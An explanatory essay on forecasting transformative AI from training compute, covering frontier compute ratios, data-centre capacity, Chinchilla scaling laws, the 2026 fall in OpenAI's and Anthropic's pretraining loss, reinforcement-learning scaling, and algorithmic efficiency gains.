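# How much compute early transformative AI would need, and whether it would be close to the most available

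## The two questions and the quantities they involve

Transformative AI (TAI) is artificial intelligence whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Forecasters have often tried to estimate when it might arrive by counting the arithmetic operations used to train AI models. During training, thousands of chips repeatedly adjust a model's internal numbers to improve its outputs, and outsiders can often estimate how many operations the chips performed. The absolute question is how many operations the first transformative system will take. The relative question is how that number will compare with the most computing that anyone could have put into one system at the time. The first transformative system might use nearly all of that computing or only a hundredth of it.

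Much of the appeal of forecasting AI from compute (the field's word for computation, and for the machinery that supplies it) is that operations can be counted, while ideas have no natural unit. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks the computing behind AI, also points out that many successful methods were decades old before researchers had the chips to make them competitive. But compute is only one ingredient, and other obstacles may remain even when there is enough of it. *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky's lay guide to one influential compute-based forecast, also lists researchers, experiments, and some way of giving a system a huge number of tries at the work it must learn, which could turn out to be prohibitively difficult.

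### What the system has to be able to do

Karnofsky's gloss on transformative AI is "AI powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future", which is hard to test. The forecast that Karnofsky was explaining, a 2020 draft report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, is somewhat tighter. As Epoch AI summarises it, Cotra asked about a "transformative model": a single model that, once trained and run in many copies, would change the world's course at least as profoundly as the industrial revolution did. (Several models together might have the same effect, and then it is less clear whose training to count.)

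Even the tighter version defines a system by its consequences, which nobody can check in advance, so forecasters often use stand-ins based on ability. An automated coder is a system that could do all the programming an AI developer's staff now do. Full automation of research is more demanding. Karnofsky's version, called PASTA, covers essentially every human activity needed to speed up science and technology. A system that could write flawless code for any experiment, but couldn't identify which experiments were worth running, would be an automated coder but would not fully automate research. The loosest stand-in is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

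A compute forecast is not much use unless it names its target, because the choice of target changes the answer. When OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026, the company said that the model likely marks the onset of AGI (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). If that is correct, the answer to the absolute question for AGI is a little under 10^27 operations. But in November, Epoch AI tried a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, and five other models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard for its employees (Epoch AI, *Our latest work*). That result is hard to reconcile with full automation of research.

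### Counting operations

The unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on real numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. A chip's rating is its maximum FLOP/s, while a training run's size is the total FLOP it used. These totals are so large that people compare them in orders of magnitude (OOMs), each a factor of ten. For example, 10^26 FLOP is three OOMs above 10^23 FLOP, or a thousand times as much.

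The usual unit for comparing hardware is Nvidia's H100 chip, which is rated at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Other chips are measured in "H100-equivalents". In a real training run, chips reach only part of their rated speed. Assuming they reach 30%, here and in later calculations, a single H100 would need about 50,000 years to repeat the training of GPT-6 Astra, and 200,000 H100s would need three months.

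Developers spend this capacity in three ways:

- **Training compute** is the total FLOP spent producing a model, both in pretraining, the long first stage, and in later reinforcement learning, when the model practises tasks and earns rewards for success.
- **Inference compute** is the FLOP spent running the finished model, per answer, per task or per copy.
- **Experiment compute** pays for trial runs, whose purpose is to find better training methods.

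Published compute figures for a model can mislead because they normally cover only its training and leave out most of the compute its developer used to learn how to make it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used roughly half of its 2025 compute for research and development and half for inference. Epoch had earlier estimated that most of OpenAI's 2024 research and development compute went to research and experiments rather than final training runs, and it found the same pattern at other developers.

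An answer to the absolute question also needs a date. A training requirement is the training compute needed to reach a stated capability with the methods of a stated year (Cotra used those of 2020). Better methods lower the requirement, and forecasters account for this by using effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. Scaling laws, which are regular relations between compute and performance, make extrapolation possible.

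### How large the largest runs are

OpenAI's GPT series provides a convenient scale for comparing amounts of compute. The lowest figure on the scale comes from the New York Times, as cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. The figure for GPT-4 is Epoch AI's estimate. The figures for the two models before it follow from a rule of thumb in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that, until GPT-5, each GPT took roughly a hundred times the compute of its predecessor. Near the top of the scale is Grok 4, from xAI (now SpaceXAI), which Epoch AI formerly listed as the largest known run. The largest known run is now GPT-6 Astra, as Our World in Data reported from Epoch's database on 2 December 2026.

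| Model | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| GPT-1 (2018) | 1.8 × 10^19 |
| GPT-2 | about 10^21 |
| GPT-3 | a few times 10^23 |
| GPT-4 | about 2 × 10^25 |
| Grok 4 | about 5 × 10^26 |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | about 9.4 × 10^26 |

The largest training run with a known compute figure may well not be the largest run so far. About half of the notable models in Epoch's database have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading models. The seven largest known runs all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. Anthropic is missing from that group, presumably because its largest models have no compute figure. The existing estimates are also imprecise. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* gives Epoch's 90% ranges as a factor of 3 either way for an estimate labelled "confident", 10 for "likely" and 31 for "speculative".

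The largest training runs are also growing fast. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold (0.7 orders of magnitude) a year since 2020.

### The compute ratio and its denominators

The relative question comes down to one fraction:

compute ratio = training compute of the first transformative system ÷ frontier compute when it was trained

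Frontier compute is the most compute that any single developer can devote to one system at a given time. A system is near-frontier if the ratio of its compute to frontier compute is at least 0.1. This factor of ten is a convention, and a factor of 3 or 30 would also be reasonable.

The first transformative system could need a large amount of compute and still have a low ratio. Suppose it takes 10^30 FLOP, a thousand times the largest known run of 2026. If developers by then can manage runs of 10^32 FLOP, the ratio is 0.01. Conversely, a system that took only 10^27 FLOP in 2026 would have been at or near the frontier. The ratio therefore depends heavily on the date. With frontier runs growing fivefold a year, a run that matches the frontier today falls below a ratio of 0.1 in about 17 months.

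The word "can" makes the definition hard to apply, because developers do not publish the most compute they could devote to one system. Anyone who wants a number has to use a more observable quantity as the denominator.

The compute used in the largest known training run is the easiest quantity to look up, but the developer might have been able to use several times more than it chose to.

Another candidate is the compute that the largest data centre could supply if all of it were used for one training run. In late November 2026 the largest was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's estimate. OpenAI's Stargate Abilene had 1,019,000 and the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle had 818,000. In 100 days at 30% of its rated speed, Colossus 2 would perform about 8 × 10^27 operations, or about half that at 16-bit precision, which many training runs use. A developer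 may not be able to use the whole site. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as users alongside SpaceXAI, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* notes that a site can run many jobs at once.

The largest quantity is a developer's whole stock of chips, owned or rented, across all sites. Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025 ranged from 615,000 H100-equivalents for SpaceXAI to 1,743,000 for OpenAI, with a 90% interval for OpenAI of about 1.25 to 2.19 million. Google DeepMind's median estimate was 1,583,000, but it may have had more than OpenAI.

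GPT-6 Astra is not the system in question, but it shows how far the choice can move the ratio:

| Denominator | FLOP | Ratio for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known training run (Astra itself) | 9.4 × 10^26 | 1 |
| Largest data centre, November 2026, for 100 days | about 8 × 10^27 | about 0.12 |
| OpenAI's whole stock, December 2025, for 100 days | about 9 × 10^27 | about 0.11 |

So the largest known training run only just counts as near-frontier on two of the three measures, and small changes would disqualify it. Epoch AI assumes that training runs last between two and nine months, and at nine months the data-centre ratio drops below 0.05. OpenAI's stock of chips has also grown since December 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the company's spending on compute is rising about threefold a year, and if its stock of chips has grown at the same rate, the last ratio in the table is now closer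 to 0.04.

Other adjustments have the opposite effect. OpenAI must have trained Astra some time before releasing it in September, and the biggest sites were smaller during training. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, reaching about 490,000 H100-equivalents in late February 2026. Against a site of that size, Astra's ratio is above a third. Estimates of a site's capacity can also change sharply within a week. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* shows Abilene going from 509,000 to 1,019,000 H100-equivalents between 28 October and 1 November, partly because new chips came online and partly because Epoch revised its figures.

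Of the three, the largest data centre as it stood during training is probably the best proxy for frontier compute. A developer's whole stock of chips is too demanding a measure, since a developer that used every chip for one run would have to stop serving customers and running experiments. But a developer able to train across several sites could use more compute than one data centre provides. Much of the world's compute is also outside the leading companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the top five developers together probably used less than half.

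### A frontier developer without a near-frontier system

One of the biggest developers could build the first transformative system without using near-frontier compute, as a hypothetical example shows.

Suppose that in some future year a developer's whole stock of chips can perform 10^29 FLOP in 100 days. The developer owns the world's largest data centre, which can perform 4 × 10^28 FLOP in the same time, and has done the largest training run to date, which used 10^28 FLOP. A dozen of its researchers have an idea for a new way of training. They get a small share of the chips, and their final run uses 2 × 10^26 FLOP and produces a system that automates research. The compute ratio is 0.02 against the largest run, 0.005 against the data centre and 0.002 against the stock. The run is not near-frontier on any of these measures, even though the developer is at the frontier.

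If the team also spent 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP on trial runs before it got the method right, the total comes to 2 × 10^27. The ratios rise tenfold, to 0.2, 0.05 and 0.02, and the project now qualifies when compared with the largest run. Both ways of counting are defensible. The larger total is closer to what an outsider would need to discover the method, while the final run alone is closer to what a rival would need once the method leaked.

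### Why the answer matters

If the first transformative system needs near-frontier compute, only a few companies could build it, most likely in the United States, where 72% of the world's AI compute has gone since 2022, compared with about 10% in China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The attempt would also be hard to hide. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, stress that training on this scale takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, and that governments can restrict access to chips far more easily than access to data, algorithms or finished models. If the system needs only a hundredth of frontier compute, many more organisations could make the attempt, and it could pass for ordinary commercial use of a rented part of a data centre. Rivals could also copy the system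 sooner. A rival with a tenth of the leader's compute would need about 17 months to match a run that had used all the leader's compute, if the rival's own compute grew fivefold a year. It would need less time if the run had used a smaller share, or if better methods had since reduced the compute required. If the first system had used only a hundredth of the leader's compute, the same rival would already have ten times what it needed and could start as soon as it learned the method.

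## How compute turns into capability

To estimate how many FLOP an ability would require, forecasters need to know how performance improves as compute grows. They know this very well for one narrow measure, how accurately a model predicts text, but much less well for the abilities that would make a system transformative.

### From compute to loss

A language model starts by learning to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge amount of text. As Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), researchers score it by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that came next, then averaging over all the tokens. This average is the pretraining loss, also called cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.69, and one that gave every correct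 token a probability of 0.9 would have a loss of 0.11.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues measured how loss changes with scale. They trained Transformers, the design behind nearly all language models, ranging from 768 parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of text. Loss fell as a power law in model size, in data and in compute, as long as neither of the other two was limiting performance. In a power law, each tenfold increase in the input multiplies the output by the same factor. When compute was used as efficiently as possible, loss was proportional to C^-0.05, where C is compute, so ten times the compute cut loss by 11%. Changing the network's shape, even varying the ratio of width to depth fortyfold, affected loss only slightly.

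The same work supplies the rule that most estimates of training compute rest on:

C = 6ND

Here C is the pretraining compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. To make a prediction, the model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which is two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much again, so the total is six. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. (Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for them N counts only the active ones.)

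The rule leaves open how to divide a compute budget between a bigger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of it into size. By their estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about 5.4 times as large on about 1.9 times as much data. Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that size and data should grow about equally. They then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which used about the same compute but was four times as large and trained on far less text.

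Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula for the loss L:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E, estimated at 1.69, is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with infinite data, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^a is the penalty for finite model size (A = 406.4, a = 0.34), and B/D^b is the penalty for finite data (B = 410.7, b = 0.28). The two penalties make up the reducible loss, the only part that more compute can remove.

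Suppose a developer has 10^24 FLOP. The rule C = 6ND then fixes the product of model size N and data D. The best split is where shifting a little compute between size and data no longer lowers the loss. Solving for this split at 10^24 FLOP and at ten times that budget gives the following.

| | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 41 billion | 117 billion |
| Training tokens | 4.0 trillion | 14.3 trillion |
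| Penalty for finite size | 0.100 | 0.070 |
| Penalty for finite data | 0.121 | 0.085 |
| Reducible loss | 0.221 | 0.155 |
| Total loss | 1.911 | 1.845 |

The tenfold increase in compute cuts reducible loss by 30%, but total loss by only about 3%. When compute is split optimally between model size and training data, reducible loss is proportional to C^(-ab/(a+b)), or C^-0.154, so the 30% holds at any scale. Each further tenfold increase would remove 30% of the remaining reducible loss, which is a smaller absolute reduction each time.

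In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed the data points from one of the original paper's charts and found that the published formula fitted them badly. Their fit has a = 0.35 and b = 0.37, which raises the gain from a tenfold increase in compute to 34%. It changes the split between parameters and training tokens much more. At 10^24 FLOP, the published constants imply nearly 100 tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 18, close to the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla.

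No set of constants is universal. Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that some of them depend on the vocabulary and on how software splits text into tokens, so a floor of 1.69 on one body of text can't be used to infer the floor on another.

### The fall in loss since early 2026

Developers rarely publish the loss of their best models, but OpenAI did so in November 2026 for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), its chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed the measure as a basis for shared safety standards. OpenAI tested all the models on the same code from its own codebase, which it had held out of training.

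GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Loss then changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, as the blog Don't Worry About the Vase notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model, at 0.876. Loss started to fall again with GPT-5.3, and it reached 0.761 with GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 with a model that OpenAI had not released by November. GPT-4's loss is equivalent to giving the correct token a 40% chance each time, and GPT-6.2 Astra's to giving it a 47% chance.

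METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to these data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until a break in February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. The multiple is uncertain, and METR's range is four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend. Even a fourfold speedup is surprising if scaling laws are the full explanation. With compute growing fivefold a year, Hoffmann's published formula implies that reducible loss shrinks by about 22% a year, so the absolute fall should get smaller each year.

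Larger training runs could explain much of the fall from 0.91 to 0.761. GPT-6 Astra used about 47 times as much compute as GPT-4, though some of that went into reinforcement learning. Whether that is enough depends on the floor for OpenAI's code, which OpenAI has not published. Hoffmann's exponent implies that the fall would take about 3 times the compute if the floor is zero, 19 times if it is 0.5, and 70 times if it is 0.6. So if GPT-6.2 Astra's run was about the size of GPT-6 Astra's, compute could account for the entire fall unless the floor is above about 0.58. This calculation is rough because it applies an exponent from ordinary text to code. A better one would need the plot that Raschka asked for, with training FLOP instead of dates on the horizontal axis.

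Better methods are an alternative explanation, because they achieve a lower loss with the same compute. In small-scale experiments, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, attributed a 12-fold efficiency gain between 2019 and 2025 to better data and a 3.7-fold gain to better models. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including ones that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP, and often much less, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Those models therefore used at most a ninth of GPT-6 Astra's compute.

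Neither explanation does much to explain why OpenAI's loss stayed flat for so long and then dropped. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw, a pseudonymous LessWrong user, suggests a more mundane reason, which is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years while it kept accumulating chips and research ideas. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model called Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once, and the timing fits METR's break. On this view, OpenAI fixed whatever had gone wrong, applied the backlog of ideas, and then ran a few larger training runs in quick succession on computing capacity it already had. gw calls this the null hypothesis to beat. If it is right, the fast progress is partly catch-up, and extrapolating it very far would be unjustified.

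Some of the curve's shape could also be an artefact. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised this worry, and OpenAI concedes that the held-out set is small. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this explanation but says the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens. That change came between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so it might distort the flat stretch but could hardly have caused the fall in 2026. A shift towards more code in the training data is harder to rule out. It would lower the loss on code without improving the models as much elsewhere.

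On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, lead author of the 2020 scaling laws paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve, which is close to a second measurement. According to the figures 机器之心 took from the curve, loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026. The released model Fable 5.2 is at 0.237, and an internal model from November is at 0.225. Loss fell by about 0.02 a year before April 2026 and, counting the internal model, has fallen by about 0.04 a year since.

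Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that, in METR's reading, Anthropic's loss seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than at OpenAI, partly because OpenAI's loss had been so flat beforehand. The companies used different test data, so their raw numbers are not comparable, but proportional declines give a rough comparison. In 2026 both companies' losses were falling by about 17% of their starting level per year. Before that, OpenAI's had been falling by about 2% a year and Anthropic's by 6% or 7%.

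The companies thus differ mostly in the earlier years, as we would expect from gw's account. But Anthropic's loss also sped up after a much less complete stall, which suggests a cause besides OpenAI's backlog. A pure measurement artefact looks unlikely because two companies saw a similar fall on different data.

Which explanation is right matters in practice. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, though that phrase need not mean transformative AI. Starting from the internal model's 0.732, OpenAI would reach that range in two and a half to four months at the 2026 pace, or in about one and a half to two and a half years at the earlier pace.

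### From loss to ability

Even a perfect forecast of loss would not be enough to predict what a model can do. Loss is an average over every token in the test data, and most tokens have nothing to do with whether a model can find the flaw in a proof. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked in response to OpenAI's chart that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

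Part of the difficulty is arithmetical. If a task has 20 steps that must all be right, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task 12% of the time, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it 82% of the time. A smooth gain in accuracy per step therefore looks like a sudden new ability when one measures only completed tasks. Multiple-choice tests add a different complication, because the score depends on whether the model gives the right answer a higher probability than a few particular wrong ones, while the loss depends only on the probability of the right one.

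On some tasks, models do no better than guessing until their loss drops below a threshold, and only then improve. The threshold has tended to be the same for models of different sizes, so loss is a better guide than size. Average performance across many tasks is also fairly regular. Researchers working with models of up to 6.9 billion parameters found that average error across a set of tasks followed a power law in perplexity, and they could predict this average from much smaller experiments. So a forecaster can roughly predict a model's average performance and still be badly wrong about the particular ability that matters.

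These regularities concern models that have only been pretrained, and reinforcement learning breaks the connection. The scores below, which 机器之心 gives alongside the OpenAI losses, come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
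| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o on Epoch's scale, although the two are almost equally good at predicting text. For comparison, GPT-5 scored 20 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning, which taught o1 and o3 to work through a problem at length before answering. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3, meaning it was better at predicting text, but scored 12 points lower. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

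This was Kaplan's main reservation in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool and a good way to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but Pachocki had suggested that developers also use it to set common limits on progress. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3.

Kaplan also objected that a developer could easily make its loss look worse without hurting the finished product, for instance by changing how the learning rate declines at the end of training. The remaining objection was that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, which may be harder to do safely. The point about manipulating the loss also matters for forecasting, because if technical choices can shift the loss without changing the final model's capability, small differences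 between two models' losses are weak evidence of a difference in capability.

The 2026 figures also contain a mismatch in the opposite direction. OpenAI's loss broke sharply from its trend, but neither Epoch's index nor METR's own capability index shows a break at that point. Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, suggested a possible reason in a note of 5 December, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ both in how well they predict text and in how productively they use a long stretch of output, and progress in either can raise benchmark scores. OpenAI's progress may have shifted from the second towards the first, so the indices kept climbing at about the same rate. This is only a hypothesis, but it fits the table, where the score rose between GPT-4o and o3 without any improvement in loss.

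### How reinforcement learning scales

Reinforcement learning contributes a great deal to capability, but forecasters have no scaling law for it as reliable as Hoffmann's for pretraining. Pretraining provides feedback on every token, whereas in reinforcement learning a model may write thousands of tokens and get a single reward for the whole attempt. Toby Ord estimated that the model receives less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP from reinforcement learning as from pretraining.

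Ord also made the best-known attempt to estimate the exchange rate, in October 2025, using the few charts that OpenAI had released. In one chart, of o1's results on the mathematics competition AIME, multiplying the compute for reinforcement learning by 100 raised the score from about 33% to 66%, while multiplying the compute used at run time by 100 raised it from about 20% to 80%. On a logarithmic scale the first line is about half as steep as the second, so going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning alone would take about 10,000 times as much compute. This is consistent with a chart for o3, whose score rose from 26% to 88% as compute for reinforcement learning increased 10,000-fold.

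To compare this with pretraining, Ord used two earlier estimates that a hundredfold increase in training compute, roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next, improves a model about as much as a thousandfold increase in run-time compute. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as run-time compute for the same improvement, six instead of three, so matching one GPT generation would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

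Reinforcement learning was still worth scaling at first, because it started from so little compute that large increases barely changed the total. On Ord's illustrative figures, it added about 1% to the compute used to train o1 and about 10% for o3. By Grok 4, in July 2025, xAI was apparently spending as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining. From there, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies total training compute by 5.5. Ord expected perhaps one more jump of this kind before "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

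The estimate is fragile because it multiplies several rough ratios in an exponent. If reinforcement learning needed one and a half times as many orders of magnitude as thinking time, instead of twice as many, the millionfold increase would shrink to about 30,000-fold. The charts also had no numbers on their compute axes and covered only one kind of problem. One reply to Ord pointed to Grok 4 Fast, a cheap model that scored much higher on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzle benchmark than existing models did at the same cost. Newer methods can beat a curve drawn from older ones. Other commentators agreed with Ord about the direction, and argued that the rapid gains came from reinforcement learning catching up with pretraining in scale, which can happen only once.

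Progress since then does not settle the question. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of progress in April and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. The best fit was a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived, followed by a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models. If the steeper trend lasts, it will exceed what Ord's argument would suggest, but much of the period Epoch studied fell in the phase when gains took little compute. By June 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 162 on Epoch AI's index, 12 points above GPT-5. But by then pretraining was improving again, and nobody outside the companies can say how much of the gain came from each stage of training.

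The timing of the speed-ups gives some support to the idea of a one-off. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist separated the frontier trend by company. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did not do so until late 2025. Many people attribute the later change to AI helping to build AI, but nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic made the same shift to large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI had made a year earlier. If so, each developer gets the speed-up once, and a forecaster who counted the two changes as successive accelerations would expect too much progress in the next few years.

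Reinforcement learning also has a limit that has little to do with FLOP, because it needs tasks on which a program or another model can check whether an attempt succeeded. Anthropic runs thousands of such training environments. The acceleration Epoch AI found was mainly in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check automatically. Its fourth measure showed no acceleration, though the data go back only about a year before reasoning models. That measure was built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that allows a model five attempts and no outside tools. Full automation of research would require deciding which experiments are worth running, and those decisions seem harder to check than answers in a maths competition. The reward may arrive months later, if at all, and extra compute alone will not make it arrive sooner.

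## How better methods lower the requirement

A scaling law describes how performance improves with compute for one particular way of training. Better ways of training lower the amount of compute required. Estimates of how fast it falls range from less than twofold to sixtyfold a year, largely because researchers have measured different things.

### Effective compute

Effective compute puts chips and methods on a single scale:

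E = C × S

C is the physical compute of a training run, and S is the efficiency of its methods relative to a base year. (E here is not the floor on loss in Hoffmann's formula.) If 2026 methods need a third of the compute that 2025 methods needed, S is 3 with 2025 as the base year, and a run of 10^26 FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to 3 × 10^26 FLOP of 2025-style training. An ability that required 10^27 FLOP in 2025 therefore requires about 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP a year later.

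Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, explained effective compute by imagining the models of 2012 scaled up until they matched those of 2018. The scaling would use more compute, parameters and data and some tuning, but "nothing more clever than that". The compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold over that period, and they estimated that better methods had cut the compute needed 25-fold, so effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies recent yearly gains of 1.5× from cheaper hardware, 2.5× from higher spending and 3× from better methods, which gives growth in effective compute of about 11× a year.

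Multiplying like this works only if a better method increases effective compute by the same factor in a run of 10^20 FLOP as in one of 10^26. On a graph of capability against the logarithm of compute, such a method shifts the whole line to the left by the same distance. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* draws the old and new methods as parallel lines, but warns that this is oversimplified. If the new line is steeper, S depends on the size of the run, so no single number describes a year's progress.

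### What retraining old models shows

The most direct way to measure S is to fix a level of performance and find the least compute that reaches it. Hernandez and Brown chose the level of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier whose five best guesses include the right label 79.1% of the time on ImageNet, a standard test. They retrained most of the later designs from public code and counted the operations each one needed to match AlexNet. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed a 44th of the compute. The requirement therefore fell by a factor of 1.7 a year, halving about every 16 months. Over the same seven years, Moore's law, the long-running trend in hardware, gave only an 11× improvement.

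The exact figure depends on some arbitrary choices. AlexNet was within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and if its training had stopped there, the reduction in compute would have been 30-fold. The rate of improvement also varies by task. In machine translation, a Transformer matched a system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute.

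A more serious limitation is that the measurement can begin only once somebody has reached the chosen level of performance. The 44-fold saving therefore excludes AlexNet's own improvement over its predecessors, although scaling them up to the same accuracy might have taken an enormous amount of compute. Hernandez and Brown guessed that DQN, an early game-playing system, could easily have needed 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo to play Go at AlphaGo's level. This omission matters a lot for transformative AI, because only progress made before the first success can reduce the compute needed to achieve it.

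### About threefold a year for language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 whose size, training data and loss on standard texts were public. They fitted a version of Hoffmann's formula in which each year multiplies a model's effective size and effective data by constant factors. They estimated that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold reduction a year, which people usually round to 3×.

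At this rate, better methods would have cut the compute needed by a factor of about 22,000 from 2014 to 2023. Ho and colleagues were wary of that number because the largest reduction in their data was less than half that size. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so better methods accounted for roughly 40% of the growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude.

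New methods and bigger training runs tended to arrive together, so their effects are hard to separate. The fit also wrongly assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. According to Epoch AI, Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could cut the estimated growth rate to as little as a ninth of its current value.

Other evidence points to a similar rate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports the price of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Among models that anyone can download, that price fell 3.2-fold a year after removing the effect of cheaper hardware, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed a rate of about 4× a year in 2025. The GPQA prices reflect the cost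 of running models rather than training them, so the agreement is weaker support than it seems.

The threefold rate also covers only pretraining. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much on some benchmarks as they would have from ten times the pretraining compute. Epoch's author guesses that the requirement falls about 10× a year when everything after pretraining is included, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, but says the guess could change from day to day. One reason to doubt the 10× rate is that it would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, and their designs don't look different enough for that.

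The assumed rate of improvement soon dominates a forecast. Suppose an ability requires 10^30 FLOP with the methods of 2026. Five years later it would require 4 × 10^27 FLOP if methods improved 3× a year, but only 10^25 at 10× a year, which is less than GPT-4 used. Cotra's 2020 forecast may have been off by more than a decade because it assumed too slow a rate. These estimates of the rate all use data from before the 2026 acceleration that Cotra and Denain found in OpenAI's pretraining loss.

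### Why followers improve faster than leaders

Separating frontier progress from catch-up progress resolves some of the disagreement. Frontier progress is the improvement in what the largest training runs can achieve that comes from better methods. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to do something a model can already do.

Catch-up can be much faster, partly because developers can use distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. The usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, so the whole difference is counted as a gain in efficiency. Followers also know that the target is reachable, and often roughly how the leader reached it.

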